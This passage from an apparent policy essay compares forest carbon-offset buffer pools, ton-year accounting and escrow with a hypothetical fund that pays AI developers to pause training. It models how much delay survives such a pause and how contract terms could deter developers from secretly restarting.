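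For example, a project that earns 1,000 credits might put 150 in the pool and sell 850. If a fire releases 100 tons of carbon dioxide, the regulator cancels 100 credits from the pool, and buyers' credits remain valid. The pool covers only losses outside the owner's control.

The pool is probably much too small. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) reports that projects had contributed about 31 million credits by January 2022, roughly 6 million of them for fire. It estimates that in less than a decade, fires had used up at least 95 percent of the credits meant to cover fire for a century. One disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits for disease and insects.

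Later reports from one project in Washington State support the concern about fire. CarbonPlan (2023), a climate research group, found that the project had lost over 5.5 million tons in three reporting periods, almost as much as the whole programme had reserved for fire by January 2022. The regulator can cover fires with credits contributed for other risks, but that leaves fewer credits for those risks. New projects add credits to the pool, but each brings more forest that can burn. Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, call the pool "effectively insolvent".

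An AI fund could keep a similar reserve by promising its donors less restraint than it buys. Suppose it pays five developers to wait 12 months each, a total of 60 developer-months, and promises donors 50. If one developer restarts after two months, the fund loses ten developer-months and still keeps its promise. But that restart gives the other four a reason to follow, and if they all restart immediately, the fund is left with only ten developer-months. A reserve works best when losses are independent, and restarts by competing developers are far less independent than losses of forests in different states.

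Another remedy is to award credits according to how long carbon stays stored, which carbon markets call *ton-year accounting*. In a simple version, storing one ton for 100 years earns a full credit, and storing it for one year earns a hundredth of a credit. An owner whose forest burns after 30 years has earned 0.3 credits per ton and owes nothing. But storing 100 tons for one year also earns a full credit, even though nearly all of that carbon may be in the atmosphere a year later.

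A fund could pay developers for each month they wait to train, but it would have to work out how much later the next models would arrive, because a month of waiting usually delays them by less than a month.

### How much of a 12-month pause survives

Carrilho and Wunder think it would be exceptional for landholders to clear forest faster than usual after a programme ends, as they might if they had spent their payments on chainsaws. AI developers would normally train faster after a pause, because they would keep acquiring chips during it.

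Gan's model of the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists can be used to estimate the effect. In the model, the transition takes 18 months at full speed. Compute quadruples every year, but research capacity (the rate at which a developer can get research done with a given AI model) grows with the square root of compute, so it only doubles.

If research capacity is 1 when the contract begins, it is 2^(t/12) after *t* months. The work a developer does between two dates is proportional to the growth in capacity between them. Without a pause, the work takes from month 0 to month 18. With a 12-month pause, the developer does the same work between month 12 and an unknown month T:

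> 2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1
>
> 2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1 + 2^(12/12) ≈ 3.83

This gives a T of about 23.2 months, so the pause delays the finish by only 5.2 months. The developer restarts with twice the research capacity it started with, and completes in 11.2 months the work that would have taken 18 without the pause. The lasting share is 44 percent, slightly less than the half assumed in the invented example of five developers. The calculation allows for better models speeding up research, because they do so equally with and without the pause.

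Stopping chip purchases as well would preserve more of the delay, but how much depends on what happens afterwards.

| Chip supply | Work finishes | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases continue, or the developer buys the missing chips as soon as the pause ends | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| The developer never gets the missing chips, but later deliveries follow the original schedule | Month 25.2 | 7.2 months |
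| Compute stops growing for a year, then grows at its old rate from its old level | Month 30 | 12 months |

In the middle case, a developer that starts with one unit of compute would have had four by month 12, so it permanently loses three. The loss matters less over time because later deliveries are much larger. Research capacity after the pause is √(2^(t/6) − 3), and the developer reaches the required total at about month 25.2.

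Chipmakers would also have to stop expanding for a year to preserve the full 12 months. A contract with developers couldn't achieve that, and chipmakers would want compensation too.

The result also depends on how much work remains when the pause begins. With chip purchases continuing, a 12-month pause has these effects:

| Work remaining at full speed | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.6 months |
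| 9 months | 8.1 months |
| 18 months | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 2.0 months |

A late pause preserves more delay because the extra chips have less work left to speed up. In Gan's calibration, AI needs about 15 months to get halfway through the capability range and only three more to complete it, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half. But a fund that waited for those last three months could easily miss them. A late pause also leaves a more dangerous model in use during the pause.

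The longer the pause, the larger the share of it that becomes lasting delay. With 18 months of work remaining, a six-month pause delays the finish by 2.4 months, a two-year pause by 12.5 and a three-year pause by 21.6. The developer can make up at most 18 months of any pause, because it can't finish the work before it restarts.

Slowing capability research throughout delays a developer about as much as a one-year pause does. Gan calculates that if a developer halved the share of compute it used for capability research, it would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18. A contract for this slowdown would last almost twice as long as a 12-month pause, but it would let the developer keep improving its models.

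### When temporary delay is worth buying

Releasing a ton of carbon dioxide ten years later prevents some warming in the meantime, and the Ugandan trial found that such a delay can be worth more than it costs. But the ton still ends up in the atmosphere, where it does much of the same damage. With AI, safety research done during a pause can make the postponed models less dangerous when they arrive.

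In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. A 12-month pause delays the first advance after the restart by 12 months but the last one by only 5.2 months. If safety research continues at its usual pace, the danger at that last stage therefore falls by about 36 percent instead of 64 percent.

The developer could increase this benefit by using some of its idle compute for safety research. In the model, quadrupling the share of compute used for safety research makes that research 1.5 times as productive. Over a 12-month pause, this adds the equivalent of six months of safety research, slightly more than the 5.2 months gained from the lasting delay. The danger at the last stage would then fall by about 62 percent.

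A fund might therefore gain as much from a clause requiring safety research as from the delay itself. The developer would charge more for such a clause, because it couldn't sell the compute used for that research to customers, and the clause would be hard to police.

In Gan's model of two rival countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 27 percent if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 7 percent if they pause for 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to complete the transition ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower also completes its programme, and its safety research advances only half as fast, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent, so delay achieves almost nothing unless the follower also improves its safety research.

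The benefit also depends on how quickly AI would otherwise advance. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed and the danger on the leader's side is the same, a 24-month pause leaves a 26 percent risk instead of 7 percent.

Governments can use the pause too, and they have all 12 months before the next advance. That might be enough time to pass a law or begin installing the monitoring equipment that the AI Futures Project expects to take one or two years to prepare. If a law or treaty took effect before the contract ended, the restraint could continue without further payments.

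However, governments would have less time to respond once development resumed, because 18 months of progress would arrive in 11.2 months. Gan's model includes the risk from each advance in capability and from each month spent with a given AI system, but adds no risk for the faster pace itself. If society needs time to adapt to each new system, the model overstates the value of a pause followed by faster development.

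If nobody used the time well, the fund would have done little more than postpone the same dangers and benefits. A shared pause costing $20 billion to $35 billion for five developers would then come to roughly $4 billion to $7 billion per month of lasting delay.

### Keeping both sides to the contract

Either side may want to leave early. The developer will be more tempted to leave as its chips accumulate. The fund may run out of money, or it may decide that a developer no longer needs paying once it has fallen behind, as the leader in a technology-sharing deal might. In Ecuador, Etchart and colleagues found that landowners were deeply unsure of their rights when the payments stopped, and that the contracts favoured the state.

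Suppose a developer would receive $5 billion for a 12-month pause but could gain a head start worth $10 billion by secretly restarting. How much it would risk by restarting depends on the payment terms.

| Payment terms | Developer's loss if caught in month 1 | Developer's loss if caught in month 12 | How the fund could back out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at signing | Nothing | Nothing | It can't, because it has already paid |
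| Everything at signing, with repayment on breach | $5bn, if a court can collect it | $5bn, if a court can collect it | It could allege a breach |
| Equal payments at the end of each quarter | $5bn | $1.25bn | It could stop paying |
| Everything from escrow in month 12 | $5bn | $5bn | It could dispute compliance |
| The same escrow, plus a $15bn deposit from the developer | $20bn | $20bn | It could dispute compliance |

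In *escrow*, a neutral party holds the money and releases it when the contract's conditions are met. This would have protected Ecuador's landowners from the suspension, because the government would have had to deposit the money before they gave anything up. It also lets a developer accept a single payment at the end without trusting the fund. But the fund would have to raise the full price before the pause began, which would be difficult for a charity that relies on annual donations.

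Rolling payments are easier to finance, but they deter a developer least in the final months, when few payments remain. The fund could reduce this problem by renewing the contract every quarter for another 12 months, so that a developer always had a year of payments to lose. But each renewal would probably cost more than the last, because restarting with more chips would be more valuable. High crop prices similarly draw idle American farmland back into production.

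A repayment clause lets the developer decide whether breaking the contract is worth the repayment. If the head start is worth $10 billion, a developer can repay the $5 billion and still profit. A developer close to bankruptcy may be unable to repay and have little to lose by gambling on a new model.

Only the terms with a deposit put more at risk than the head start is worth. Even then, they deter a developer only if it expects inspectors to catch it. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of discovering the run, and the developer keeps the $10 billion advantage either way, it must stand to lose at least $20 billion. Anthropic could put up a $15 billion deposit, but a smaller developer might not be able to. US courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that are out of proportion to the harm from a breach, so the contract would have to justify the size of the deposit.

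The threat that rivals will restart can also help deter cheating, if they would really do it. Gan tests this in the model of two countries. In the main example, a country that catches the other cheating gains 1.2 by restarting, because it regains its chance of winning, and loses 0.8 in extra costs and risk. It would therefore restart, so its rival has reason to believe the threat. This punishment costs the fund nothing, but it ends the pause the fund paid for.

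Sealing idle chips makes cheating slower and easier to detect, because a developer would have to break the seals before it could train. It doesn't lengthen the delay if the developer can unseal the chips when the contract ends. The developer would then restart with everything it had accumulated, and a 12-month pause would still delay the finish by only 5.2 months. Sealed chips can't be used to serve customers or run safety research, so the fund would pay more and might get less safety for its money.

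Destroying chips has a more lasting effect, much as selling their animals kept Ecuador's highland households from returning to grazing. But if a developer's compute had quadrupled during the pause, it would have to destroy three-quarters of its chips to return to its starting level. If new deliveries then continued on schedule, the lasting delay would rise only from 5.2 months to 7.2. For a company that spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, those two extra months could cost tens of billions of dollars. The developer would also lose the ability to restart if the fund stopped paying, so it would probably want all the money before it destroyed anything.
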